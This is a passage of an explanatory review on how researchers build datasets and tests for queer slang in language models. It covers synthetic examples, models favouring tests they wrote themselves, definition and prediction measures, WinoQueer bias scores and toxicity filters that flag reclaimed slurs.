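Neither study counted slang words, but the results matter for collecting slang this way. If slang appears mostly in conversations about rejection and coming out, a system can use the topic to guess that a word is slang. It might then fail to recognize "shade" as slang in a conversation about the office printer.

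Personas can also distort how offensive the language is. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, compared 10 chats in which teenagers role-played cyberbullying with 120 that three models generated from the same four scenarios. The profanity rate was 8.73% for the teenagers playing bullies, 8.91% for Llama 3.3's bullies and 37.64% for Grok-2's. GPT-4o used far less profanity than the teenagers, although the prompt allowed it. Three experts, who did not know where each excerpt came from, saw cyberbullying in all the excerpts from the teenagers, Llama and Grok but in only two-thirds of GPT-4o's.

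Synthetic dialogue can therefore be too polite or too abusive, depending on the model. The study did not examine slang, and its few "authentic" chats were acted. But a model that avoids offensive words would probably also avoid reclaimed slurs, the words builders most need for testing filters.

Using more personas can make generated examples more varied. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes a system that selects 2,285 personas from a pool of 457,000 and has eight models write hate speech aimed at 34 identity groups. The system uses personas because fixed prompts often produce repetitive text. The same approach could generate examples of friendly slang, but even thousands of personas would be limited to the slang the models have learned.

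### When a model writes its own test

Developers want data on queer slang partly because they suspect that models handle it poorly. If they use a model to generate test data, the test can have the same gaps as the model. Suppose a model can define "tea" as gossip but can't define "read" in "she read him", which can mean that she insulted him wittily. If developers ask it for 100 slang sentences with definitions, it may leave out "read", and the test will not reveal the gap. Or it may include the word with the wrong definition, and a model that gives the correct ballroom meaning will lose a point. In both cases the test favours the model that generated it and others with the same gaps.

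The best evidence for this effect comes from translation. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages that models handle less well, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the texts into English, and each model graded all three translations of the texts it had written. On average, each model's grades placed its own translations first. A smaller bias remained when an independent program did the grading, so some of the advantage came from the texts themselves.

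Xu and colleagues conclude that models asked to write both a text and its translation avoid writing what they cannot translate well. When Gemini wrote a Bemba text and its English translation together, instead of the Bemba text alone, its error score for translating such texts fell from 8.49 to 2.73. The other two models improved only slightly. A model that writes both a slang sentence and its definition for a test could similarly avoid terms it cannot define.

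In a separate test with chatbot prompts, the bias was close to zero in English and Korean and much stronger in Bemba and Aymara. Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to limited knowledge, which makes a model's writing repetitive and distinctive. Most of the slang in the existing datasets is English, but a model can know English very well and still know little about a ballroom term. Xu and colleagues did not test slang, but their explanation implies that the bias is probably small for "slay" and larger for rare terms. It may also be larger for slang from African American and Latine communities, which models generally handle worse, according to Veloso and colleagues. *Silencer* (2025) also reports that models generally do better on tests they generated themselves.

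Dilsiz and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. Seven small models filled in a missing slang term correctly 4% of the time on the Urban Dictionary examples and only 1% on Gemini's scenarios. Dilsiz and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the Urban Dictionary examples in training, and they recommend writing new text for tests. Artificial data does have the advantage of being new. But the study did not test Gemini, so it does not show whether Gemini would have had an advantage on its own scenarios.

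### Checking artificial examples

For each term, a builder should give the model a few sentences that people have actually said or written, along with a definition that speakers have approved, and ask for new sentences that use the term in the same sense. Sending traceable Reddit comments to a company's model would raise the problems of consent and privacy again, so film dialogue or sentences from willing contributors are better examples. The builder should also search the output for phrases copied from the examples.

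Generating more sentences than necessary and keeping the most varied helps. For all three models Xu and colleagues tested, the bias was smaller with the 50 most varied of 200 texts than with the 50 most repetitive, though it did not disappear for Gemini or GPT.

Next, the builder compares how often each term and sense appears in the artificial data and in real text. SLAyiNG filtered its published sentences too heavily for them to serve as the real text, so someone needs to label a random sample of the kind of text the system will process. The invented counts below show what this comparison can reveal.

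| Sense of "mother" | 200 real sentences | 200 artificial sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 120 | 14 |
| Head of a ballroom house | 30 | 6 |
| Praise for a star | 50 | 180 |

A system that labelled every sentence "praise" would be right for 90% of the artificial sentences and 25% of the real ones. The two sets are also worth comparing on length, swearing and subject matter.

Speakers from the relevant communities should then judge a mixture of real and artificial sentences without knowing which is which. They can explain what the slang means, whether anyone would say the sentence, and whether they think a person wrote it. If they identify the source correctly for 80 out of 100 sentences, the artificial ones are noticeably different. Guessing would produce a result near 50.

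Even sentences that pass this test can form an unrealistic collection. In Kazemi and colleagues' study, experts rated the realism of Llama's excerpts at 4.36 out of 5 and the teenagers' at 4.38. But when a GPT model classified the messages, 81% of those from the victim's supporters in Llama's chats were apologies or defences, compared with 25% in the teenagers' chats. The supporters' jokes made up 0.1% of messages in Llama's chats and 5.4% in the teenagers'. Experts who read one excerpt at a time could easily miss such differences, so builders need to compare frequencies as well as ask for judgements.

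People are better suited than models to the blind test. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores to their own answers, even after the researchers controlled for answer quality. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families.

The builder should also hold back some real sentences that were not used to generate the data. If the data is for a test, the builder can run several systems on both the artificial and the real sentences. If the systems rank differently on the two sets, the builder should trust the ranking from the real sentences. SLAyiNG and SLANG-Q can supply these sentences, although some models may have already seen them.

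To test artificial examples as training data, the developer trains one model with them and one without, and compares the two on the held-back sentences. Training a third model on repeated copies of the real examples is also useful, because earlier research cited in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) found that this simpler method sometimes works about as well as generated data in hate-speech detection.

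Wu and Sun ran a similar comparison on general slang. They trained a small Llama model on 1,000 examples, either generated by GPT-4o or taken from the dictionary, then scored how closely its definitions matched the dictionary's. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.49 with GPT-4o's examples and to 0.50 with the dictionary's human-written ones. Neither set made much difference when the model only had to choose among four definitions. Artificial examples thus gave much of the small benefit that real ones did.

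Each artificial sentence needs a label recording the method, the model and its version, the prompt, the date and any real sentence it was based on. Without these labels, another team could collect the sentences and treat them as evidence of how queer people talk. Developers should also report results on artificial sentences separately from results on real ones.

### Suitable uses

Artificial examples cannot show how common a word is, who uses it or whether its meaning is changing. They are also poor evidence of how friends signal that an insult is a joke, since that depends on their relationship, which the model has to invent. Developers need real conversations to study these questions.

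Artificial examples work well for controlled pairs, such as the two sentences about spilling tea, where realism matters less than changing one thing at a time. They can also cover rare cases, such as the 41 SLANG-Q terms without a usable example. Speakers could write a few sentences for each term, and a model could produce variations. A model is likely to know least about such terms, so speakers should check every variation.

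Artificial sentences can also protect the privacy of people whose real comments would be easy to trace. A builder could publish the artificial sentences in place of the Reddit comments and keep the comments for private testing, but this would still reveal the slang itself.

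## Testing whether a model understands the slang

To find out whether a model understands "shade", a tester can ask it for a definition or measure how well it predicts sentences containing the word. Asking for a definition works with any chatbot, but someone has to judge the answers. Measuring prediction avoids this judging but requires the probability the model gave to each token, which companies don't always release. *Toward Informal Language Processing* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI had already stopped providing these probabilities for its newer models.

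The two tests can also give different results. A model trained on many examples of the phrase "she ate and left no crumbs" will predict "crumbs" easily, even if it would explain the phrase as a literal comment about eating. Denitto and Savoldi used definitions to test models on SLANG-Q, while Veloso and colleagues used prediction on SLAyiNG. Neither team tried both tests on the same models.

Earlier studies tested models on general slang. Sun and colleagues tested whether models could detect slang in film subtitles. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 84.4 out of 100, and RoBERTa, a much smaller model that they had trained for the task, scored 84.2. Mei and colleagues had models explain new Urban Dictionary terms. GPT-4 was 47% accurate when asked directly and 79% accurate when told to reason step by step. The much smaller Mistral 7B improved from 43% to 69%, so the wording of the prompt mattered more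 than the choice of model. These models are now obsolete, but the prompt had a similar effect in the tests on queer slang.

### Asking for a definition

Denitto and Savoldi asked four models for definitions of one to three sentences. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is commercial, and three that anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. One version of the prompt addressed the model as a "language expert", and the other addressed it as a "queer internet slang expert" and said that the term was queer slang. With each version, the model received either the term alone or the term with its example sentence from SLANG-Q, making four conditions in total.

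The table shows the conditions and the share of definitions that the researchers judged correct when they read a sample.

| Condition | What a correct answer suggests | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term alone, general framing | The model offers the queer sense without a hint | 70% | 64% |
| Term alone, slang framing | The model learned the queer sense or can guess it from the word | Not checked | Not checked |
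| Term and sentence, general framing | The model recognises the queer sense in use | Not checked | Not checked |
| Term and sentence, slang framing | The model can find the meaning with both hints | 100% | 90% |

The researchers read 200 definitions, 50 from each model in each of the two conditions they checked. Without hints, 26% of Claude's definitions and 28% of Llama's were wrong, and the rest were partly correct. With both hints, neither model gave a completely wrong definition, though 10% of Llama's were only partly correct.

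When the models were given no hints, many of their errors came from slang words that also have an ordinary meaning. Claude defined "ace" in terms of success or skill and "fruity" as a quality of fruit or of a voice or sound. In other cases, Llama invented a meaning for "afab" ("assigned female at birth"), and Claude linked "enbian" to queer identity but made up a Chinese origin for it.

With both hints, Llama's mistakes were subtler. It recognised "twimbo" as gay slang but explained it as a blend of "twink" and "bear" instead of "twink" and "bimbo". It described "bi panic" as alarm at a threat to one's bisexuality, but the phrase is usually a joke about being flustered by someone attractive.

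The improvement is too large to be chance, but the samples are too small to rank the models precisely, such as Claude and Llama, which had 35 and 32 correct definitions without hints. Claude could still make mistakes despite its perfect score with both hints, since a model that was wrong 6% of the time would get 50 out of 50 about once in 20 tries. Denitto and Savoldi report no agreement score for these judgements and do not say whether they knew which model had written each definition.

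### Why the automatic scores miss the improvement

Denitto and Savoldi also used two automatic measures, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, to score every definition against a reference definition and two shorter rewordings of it. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both definitions in the same order. BERTScore represents each word in its context as a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are, so synonyms can raise the score.

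Every model had a BERTScore of 0.85 or 0.86 in every condition. Claude's score rose from 0.85 without hints to 0.86 with both, while its share of correct definitions rose from 70% to 100%. ROUGE-L scores ranged only from 0.14 to 0.18.

ROUGE-L can score a wrong definition higher than a correct one. Suppose the reference definition of "ace" is "a person who is asexual". The wrong answer "a person who is excellent" shares four of its five words with the reference and scores 0.80. The correct answer "someone who feels little or no sexual attraction" shares only "who" and scores about 0.15.

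BERTScore's mistakes are less extreme, but its scores tend to fall in a narrow range. A wrong definition written in dictionary style still resembles a right one, so correcting it may barely change the average. If wrong definitions scored 0.84 and right ones 0.86, a model that got 26% of definitions wrong would average about 0.855, and correcting all of them would raise that average by only 0.005.

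An answer's length can affect its BERTScore more than its correctness does. Before testing the models, Denitto and Savoldi had GPT-5.5 reword each reference definition at three lengths and checked that the meaning stayed the same. The average BERTScore fell from 0.924 for rewordings of about 22 words to 0.896 for those of about 11. That drop of 0.028 is nearly three times the difference between the highest and lowest scores in the main experiment. When they read the models' answers, Denitto and Savoldi found that a correct answer can also lose points for adding a word's ordinary meaning or explaining the example sentence.

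The 0.91 score labeled "human" is also misleading. It compares the reference definitions with GPT-5.5's rewordings of them, so it measures how similar a paraphrase is to its original. Someone who knew the slang well but had not seen the reference definitions might score much lower.

Nor does 0.85 mean that the models were close to that level. *BERTScore* (2019) recommends making scores easier to read by subtracting a baseline *b*, the average score for pairs of random sentences:

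rescaled score = (raw score − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

If *b* were 0.83, raw scores of 0.85, 0.86 and 0.91 would become 0.12, 0.18 and 0.47. Rescaling makes the gap to the "human" score clearer, but it can't improve how well the measure separates right definitions from wrong ones, because the order of the scores stays the same.

These problems also weaken the comparison between types of slang. Terms that queer speakers share with other communities, such as "slay", had the lowest automatic scores. Denitto and Savoldi attribute this to ambiguity, but differences in how people word the definitions could also lower the scores. People who know the slang should grade at least a sample of answers from every condition, without knowing which model or prompt produced each one.

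### What the definitions reveal about knowledge

Claude's 70% score without hints probably understates what it knew. An "ace" can be an expert, so a general language expert who gave that definition would not be wrong. The prompt also discouraged listing several meanings unless people often use them in similar contexts. An answer that omits the queer sense therefore doesn't prove that the model never learned it.

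Claude's 100% score with both hints may overstate what it had learned, because the example sentence can give the meaning away. Neither Claude nor Llama could define "lesbotorium" from the word alone, but both defined it correctly when given the example sentence. Inferring meaning from context is useful, and people learn slang the same way, but ordinary conversation usually gives fewer clues than Urban Dictionary's examples.

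The hand-checked conditions differ in both framing and context, so comparing them can't show which hint helped more. A builder with time to grade only one more condition should choose the sentence with the general framing. This is closest to ordinary use, because a chatbot or moderation system usually has some surrounding text but isn't told that "tea" is slang. The term alone with the slang framing is a better test of what the model learned in training.

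SLANG-Q also can't show whether a model mistakes other uses of a word for slang. Every example uses its term in the queer sense, so a model that always explained "bear" as a large, hairy gay man would do well on the test but misinterpret a story about the animal. The sentences with unrelated senses that Denitto and Savoldi discarded would make good test questions. A few invented words, described as queer slang, would also show whether a model responds to an unknown term by saying that it is unfamiliar.

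*The SlangTrack Dataset* (2026) takes this approach to general slang. It consists of sentences that use the same words in slang and ordinary senses. The best model, which the researchers trained for the task, had an F1 score of 92% for ordinary uses but only 72% for slang. These figures are not directly comparable with SLANG-Q's, but they suggest that recognising slang without being told to expect it is harder than defining it.

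### Whether the models had seen the sentences

Urban Dictionary is public, so the models may have been trained on SLANG-Q's sentences. To check, Denitto and Savoldi gave the models a multiple-choice quiz on 100 of the sentences. Each question offered the original sentence, versions in which GPT-5.5 had changed a few words, and a "none of these" option. If a model often picks the originals, its training data probably included them. Models also tend to pick some answer positions more than others, so the researchers first found the positions each model rarely picked and then put the original there. The quiz gives a minimum and a maximum estimate of how many sentences the model had memorised.

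| Model | Estimated share memorised |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3–62.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.8–17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.5–15.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% |

Claude's result suggests that its training text contained much of this material. The reference definitions came from other sources, so the result does not show that Claude had memorised the answers. But a model trained on an Urban Dictionary example was probably also trained on the definition next to it, which may mean the same as the reference definition. A tester could check whether this helped by comparing Claude's accuracy on the sentences it recognised with its accuracy on the rest.

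Qwen's training text may have included the sentences despite its 0% score, because models don't memorise everything they are trained on. A model might also score high on sentences it was never trained on, because the originals sound more natural than the altered versions. A tester could check this by running the same quiz on new, unpublished sentences. If Claude picked the originals there too, the estimate of 57–62% would be too high.

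Developers have released stronger models since these experiments, so the results do not show how well the best current systems perform. SLANG-Q is public, and anyone with access to a newer model can repeat the test. But newer models may have seen SLANG-Q in training, and the condition with both hints leaves little room for improvement. Testers will learn more from rare terms, ordinary uses of the slang words, and sentences that have never been online.

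### Measuring prediction

To measure prediction, a tester records the probability that the model gives to each token in a text and works out its bits per byte (BPB), the total surprise in bits divided by the length in bytes:

BPB = −(log₂ *p*₁ + log₂ *p*₂ + … + log₂ *p*ₙ) / *B*.

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities of the *n* tokens, and *B* is the number of bytes. The table gives invented figures for two models reading "Mother has tea".

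| Token | Bytes | Model A: probability | Model A: bits | Model B: probability | Model B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 6 | 1/256 | 8 | 1/256 | 8 |
| has (with the space before it) | 4 | 1/16 | 4 | 1/16 | 4 |
| tea (with the space before it) | 4 | 1/4,096 | 12 | 1/64 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | | 24 | | 18 |

Model A has a BPB of 24/14, or about 1.71, and Model B has 18/14, or about 1.29. Model B predicts the sentence better, perhaps because its training text included more comments by pop fans. Dividing by bytes makes it possible to compare models that split words into tokens differently. One model may treat "enby" as a single token and another may split it into "en" and "by", but the word is four bytes long for both.

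BPB covers the whole sentence, not just the slang, which makes sentences hard to compare. Suppose the comment continues "about the new album". This adds 20 bytes, but may add only 10 bits if Model A predicts the extra words easily. The BPB then falls from 1.71 to 34/34, or 1.00, although the model gave "tea" the same probability as before. Short sentences also tend to have a higher BPB because the model has little context for the first few words. Unusual spellings can raise BPB too, even if the model would understand them.

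### Which slang the models predict worst

Veloso and colleagues measured BPB on SLAyiNG for 25 models, each with 1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The models came from *DataDecide*, for which Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained otherwise similar models on 25 different corpora to see how the choice of training text affects performance.

The models had the most trouble with sentences containing nonbinary and drag slang. They were also worse at predicting sentences with terms labelled as African American, Black or Latine than sentences whose terms had no ethnic label. Both patterns held for all 25 corpora. The two patterns overlap because Black drag and trans communities coined much of the drag slang.

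The consistency is less impressive than it sounds, partly because many of the corpora share text. Five are versions of Dolma with or without certain parts, such as Reddit or computer code, and three mix Dolma with another corpus on the list. More importantly, every model was tested on the same sentences. If the sentences with drag slang happened to be shorter or more oddly spelled, they would be harder for all 25 models, whatever their training text contained.

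Veloso and colleagues do not report controlling for sentence length, spelling or word rarity when comparing communities. They included any community with at least five terms and ten sentences, so a few unusual sentences could skew some averages. They did compare SLAyiNG with standard English versions of its sentences, which models predicted better. This comparison holds the general meaning constant, but they do not explain how they rewrote the sentences or report whether the gaps between communities remained.

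A stricter method changes only the slang word. Sun and colleagues compared the probability of "blazing" in "Good choice, that jacket is blazing" with that of "excellent" in the same place. Using 220 such pairs, they found that models gave American slang a higher probability, relative to the ordinary words, than British slang. A builder could compare "She threw shade at him" with "She threw insults at him" in the same way. Ordinary words are usually more common, so a lower probability for the slang is not surprising by itself. A larger difference for drag slang than for, say, gay men's slang would be more informative.

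Adjusting for word rarity needs more care than adjusting for length or spelling. If nonbinary people's words are rare in a corpus because its makers filtered out their writing, rarity is part of the problem that the test should detect. A tester who removed its effect completely might conclude that no gap exists. It is better to report the gap with and without the adjustment.

On present evidence, small models predict these sentences worse, but nobody has shown how much of the difference comes from the slang. The results may not apply to larger models. When Veloso and colleagues tested Dolma-trained models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, prediction improved with size for every community, and nonbinary slang began to catch up with the rest.

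### Can a model be unbiased but bad at the language?

Veloso and colleagues conclude that a model can be unbiased towards queer people and still perform poorly on their language. They base this on comparing the 25 models' BPB on SLAyiNG with their scores on WinoQueer, the benchmark of paired sentences about prejudice.

*WinoQueer* scores a model on pairs of sentences such as "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". For each pair, the tester compares the probabilities that the model gives to the shared words, here "people are sinful", in the two sentences. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the shared words have a higher probability in the sentence about LGBTQ people. The size of the difference does not affect the score.

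The ideal score is therefore 50, not zero. A model that scores 30 usually attaches the insult to straight or cisgender people, and the benchmark's makers say nobody has settled what such scores mean. Veloso and colleagues nevertheless treat lower scores as better. If any of the 25 models scored below 50, the comparison should have used the distance from 50.

The less biased models tended to have a higher BPB, meaning worse prediction. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.34, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.67 to 0.07, which includes zero. If bias and prediction were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 9% of the time (p = 0.09). That calculation treats the 25 models as independent, but many of them share training text, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

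The conclusion does not require a correlation. One model that had little bias and understood little slang would be enough to show that low bias doesn't guarantee understanding. But that model would need a WinoQueer score near 50 and clear evidence that it misunderstood the slang. BPB has no threshold that separates understanding from ignorance, so the claim in the paper's abstract that the models are "unable to process" queer language goes further than the measurements.

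Veloso and colleagues suggest that corpora with more queer slang may also contain more prejudice, because much of their text about queer people is hostile or written by outsiders. A model trained on such a corpus would predict slang better but score worse on tests for bias. This is plausible, and because the corpora are public, researchers could check it by having people label a random sample of passages containing slang from each corpus as friendly or hostile.

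Ignorance could produce the same pattern. A model that has learned almost nothing about pansexual people has no stereotype to reveal, so it may prefer each sentence in a pair about half the time and score near 50. Researchers have known about this problem for years. *StereoSet* (2020) deals with it by also checking whether a model prefers meaningful sentences to meaningless ones, then combining the results:

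combined score = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50.

A model that guesses gets 50 for language and 50 for stereotypes, so its combined score is 50. A capable model with no preference for stereotypes gets 100.

Manduru and Domeniconi (2025), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, call the problem "vacuous neutrality". They tested nine models with 0.5 to 5 billion parameters on questions about social groups. All nine were within about 15 points of neutral on a bias scale from −100 to 100, but some answered the questions badly. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, had an F1 score below 9% on questions about age and nationality where the correct answer was that nobody could tell. A low bias score from a small model is therefore weak evidence of fairness.

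However, not knowing the slang cannot fully explain the pattern. WinoQueer uses labels such as "gay" and "lesbian", not expressions such as "throw shade", and "gay" appears many times in the billions of words a model is trained on. Ignorance could explain the pattern only if models that lack the slang have also learned little about how people talk about queer groups. This gap is more likely for "pansexual" than for "gay", so testers should look at each group separately. They could also check basic knowledge by comparing "Pansexual people can be attracted to any gender" with "Pansexual people can be attracted to any Tuesday".

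### Training a model on the slang

Veloso and colleagues also continued training OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, on SLAyiNG. Its BPB on the slang fell from 1.61 to 1.34, an improvement of about 17%. They report lower WinoQueer bias scores for every group, and argue that training on friendly text by queer people can both improve a model's prediction of slang and reduce its bias.

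According to the paper's appendix, the team randomly assigned 80% of the sentences to training and 20% to testing. The improvement therefore appears to have been measured on unseen sentences, although the appendix does not state that the reported scores cover only the test set. But the model had already seen most of the terms in training. SLAyiNG has several sentences for many of its terms, and a random split puts sentences with the same term in both sets. A term with seven sentences would be missing from the training set only if all seven ended up in the test set, and the chance of that is about one in 78,000.

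So the experiment can show that the model learned to predict new sentences with familiar slang, but it gives little evidence of how the model handles slang it was not trained on. To test that, a builder should put all the sentences for a term, including those with variant spellings, in either the training set or the test set.

Some of the gain may come from the model getting used to short, informal sentences like those in SLAyiNG, rather than from learning the slang. A good control would be to train another copy of the model on the same number of ordinary sentences from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles. If that copy's BPB on SLAyiNG fell nearly as much, the slang would explain little of the improvement.

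The team trained five versions with different learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model, and presented the one that did best on SLAyiNG and WinoQueer. Using the same tests to choose a version and to report its results makes those results look somewhat better than they should. A separate validation set would have avoided this. Still, the selection did not create the improvement, because all five versions predicted the slang better than the original model, with BPB falling by between 0.18 and 0.27.

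The bias results are harder to interpret. The chosen version had an overall WinoQueer score of 50.99, almost exactly the ideal, but scores differed greatly between groups. (The appendix labels these figures "accuracy", but they appear to be bias scores.)

| Group | WinoQueer score after training (ideal: 50) |
|---|---|
| Gay | 22.6 |
| Lesbian | 37.2 |
| LGBTQ | 38.0 |
| Transgender | 47.4 |
| Queer | 53.8 |
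| Pansexual | 54.9 |
| Bisexual | 71.3 |
| Asexual | 86.1 |
| Nonbinary | 87.6 |

The trained model still preferred the stereotype in more than 85% of pairs about asexual and nonbinary people. In 77% of pairs about gay people, it preferred the sentence about straight people. With the two highest learning rates, the score for gay people fell to about 1, meaning the model attached almost every insult to straight people instead. That model is still biased, so a drop in every group's score doesn't mean the model has improved for every group.

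*WinoQueer* had already reported a similar effect from training 16 models further on either news articles about LGBTQ+ issues or tweets on LGBTQ+ topics. The average bias score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with the news and to 49.5 with the tweets, and several models ended up well below 50. That study used more than 4 million tweets, whereas SLAyiNG used only about 2,700 training sentences. When a benchmark score changes so much after so little training, the cause may be something simple, such as a more positive tone after the word "gay". Training a copy of the model on friendly sentences that don't mention queer people would help to test this.

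Veloso and colleagues' experiment shows that a small, carefully labelled dataset can change how a small model predicts slang, but not whether the model understands the slang any better. A more direct test of understanding than BPB or WinoQueer would be to have the model choose between definitions of terms such as "shade" before and after training, with some terms kept out of the training set.

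## Testing whether filters mistake the slang for abuse

Even if a site's chatbot understands queer slang, the site's filter can still flag a friendly post (a false positive) or let an abusive one through (a false negative). Developers have to count both errors, because a filter that never flags anything has no false positives but lets all the abuse through.

### Why friendly posts get high scores

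The simplest toxicity classifiers learn a weight for each word from labelled comments. For each post, they add the weights of its words to a fixed starting value, then convert the total *t* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)). Suppose the starting value is −2, "dyke" has a weight of +4, "love" has −1 and all other words have 0. The post "I love my local dyke bar" has a total of 1 and a score of 0.73, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would hide it. "People like you should disappear" has a total of −2 and a score of 0.12, so the site would publish it. Weber and colleagues describe both mistakes in real systems, which flag too many texts with queer terms and miss offensive texts without them.

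More advanced classifiers take the surrounding words into account, but they can still treat a slur as evidence of abuse if it was nearly always used abusively in their training data. Some of the information needed to recognize abuse is also missing from the text. "Look at all these dykes!" could come from a delighted lesbian at a march or from a man heckling it, and a filter that receives only the words will give both posts the same score.

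Word lists are even cruder. Dorn and colleagues, citing *Revisiting Queer Minorities in Lexicons* by Ramesh and colleagues (2022), note that popular English lists do not distinguish "gay" from "fag". This is relatively easy to fix, since someone who knows the vocabulary can read through a list and remove the neutral terms.

### Results on SLAyiNG

Veloso and colleagues ran two classifiers on SLAyiNG's 3,405 public sentences, all of which their labellers had judged harmless. One was the hate-speech filter used for the Dolma corpus, and the other was a version of HateBERT trained on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hate speech, much of it implicit. At a threshold of 0.5, the Dolma filter flagged 7.81% of the sentences (about 266) and HateBERT flagged 31.16% (about 1,061).

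Sentences with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some with other slang scored just as high, including "throw shade", "drag family" and "cunty" (roughly, fabulous in a feminine way). Veloso and colleagues suspect that the classifiers treat "cunty" as the misogynistic insult it comes from. That can't explain "drag family", which contains no insult. "Throw shade" describes an insult, so the classifiers may be reacting to hostility elsewhere in the sentence. A tester could replace "throw shade at" with "subtly insult" and see whether the score falls.

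The Dolma filter gave its highest toxicity scores to gay men's slang, while HateBERT gave its highest to bisexual women's slang. A developer therefore can't assume that one filter's results apply to another.

The percentages are false positive rates only if all the sentences are harmless, but the labels contain some errors and disagreements. Suppose 5% of the sentences (170) were harmful and both classifiers flagged all of them. The Dolma filter's false positives would fall from 266 to 96, or 3.0% of the remaining 3,235 sentences. HateBERT's rate would fall only to 27.5%. The Dolma rate is therefore much more sensitive to labelling errors than HateBERT's, which would remain high under any plausible correction.

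A low false positive rate can also mean that a filter catches very little. Veloso and colleagues tested for this with their set of 395 harmful and 395 harmless sentences. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report for four classifiers.

| Classifier | Harmful sentences caught | Harmful sentences missed | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma filter | 116 | 279 | 25 |
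| Detoxify | 217 | 178 | 53 |
| ToxiGen RoBERTa | 216 | 179 | 48 |
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 316 | 79 | 121 |

The Dolma filter flagged the fewest harmless sentences, but it missed 71% of the harmful ones. HateBERT made the fewest mistakes overall but wrongly flagged the most sentences. All four classifiers used a threshold of 0.5, so some of the difference may come from where that threshold falls on each classifier's scale.

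The F1 scores are less informative than these counts because F1 doesn't include harmless sentences that a classifier correctly leaves unflagged. A program that flagged every sentence would score 0.67 on this set, higher than three of the four classifiers. Only HateBERT scored higher, at 0.76.

The balanced set also makes flags look more reliable than they would be on a real site, where most posts are harmless. In the test, 72% of HateBERT's flags were correct. If 500 of 10,000 posts were harmful and HateBERT made mistakes at the same rates, it would correctly flag 400 posts and wrongly flag about 2,900, so only 12% of its flags would be correct.

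### QueerReclaimLex

In 2024, Dorn and colleagues tested five systems on QueerReclaimLex, their set of tweets with eight slurs inserted in turn. Two were toxicity classifiers, Google's Perspective API and the open-source Detoxify. The others were the language models GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral, which received three versions of a prompt. The basic version defined harm, the second also stated whether the tweet's author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and the third added four worked examples with explanations.

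Assuming an ingroup author, annotators judged about 15.5% of the texts harmful. With the basic prompt, GPT-3.5 flagged 97% of these, but only 18% of all its flags were correct, so it must have flagged roughly four out of five harmless texts.

Telling GPT-3.5 that the author was an ingroup member raised its F1 score from about 0.30 to 0.39, and the worked examples raised it to 0.47. The statement alone did not help LLaMA 2. The examples raised its score from 0.31 to 0.53 but reduced the share of harmful texts it caught from 90% to 78%. The examples did not help Mistral.

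The models relied heavily on the slur itself. With the basic prompt, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's harm scores, compared with at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements. The models relied less on the slur as the prompt gave more context.

The study included 464 texts whose wording made it clear that the author was an ingroup member, such as a tweet that referred to the group as "us". No model had an F1 score above 0.24 on these texts. Dorn and colleagues conclude that models do worst on the texts where friendly use should be easiest to recognise.

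But F1 is misleading here too. Judging from the reported recall, only about 15 of the 464 texts were harmful, so even a modest number of false flags would produce a very low F1. The precision and recall imply that GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60% of the harmless texts in this group, compared with about 80% in the whole set, so it may have made some use of the clues.

Detoxify had rated the tweets highly toxic, so the results also exaggerate how often filters, particularly Detoxify, flag reclaimed slurs in general. All five systems are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

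### Newer moderation models

Many sites now use language models as filters and describe their rules in a prompt. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four models built for moderation, four general-purpose models and Perspective API, which is being phased out. They used 300 social media posts, 100 each for an anti-gay slur, a racial slur against Black people and a misogynistic slur. Some systems were asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. For the rest, the researchers inferred the answer from whether the system flagged the post.

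The models agreed poorly with the annotators' majority, with kappa between −0.10 and 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time, because that share of the posts were reclaimed uses. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better than that, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. Results were worst for the racial slur.

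WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every post that used reclaimed terms. Its makers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots, and it may still do that well, but a site should test such a model before using it on users' posts.

The low agreement is partly due to the labels. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) collected them from people in the affected communities, who often disagreed with each other. On whether the anti-gay slur was reclaimed, Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.10. Even a queer person would often disagree with the majority label, so nobody should expect a filter to match it closely. Perspective API also made some clearer errors, such as giving a high score to a post that used the British word for a cigarette.

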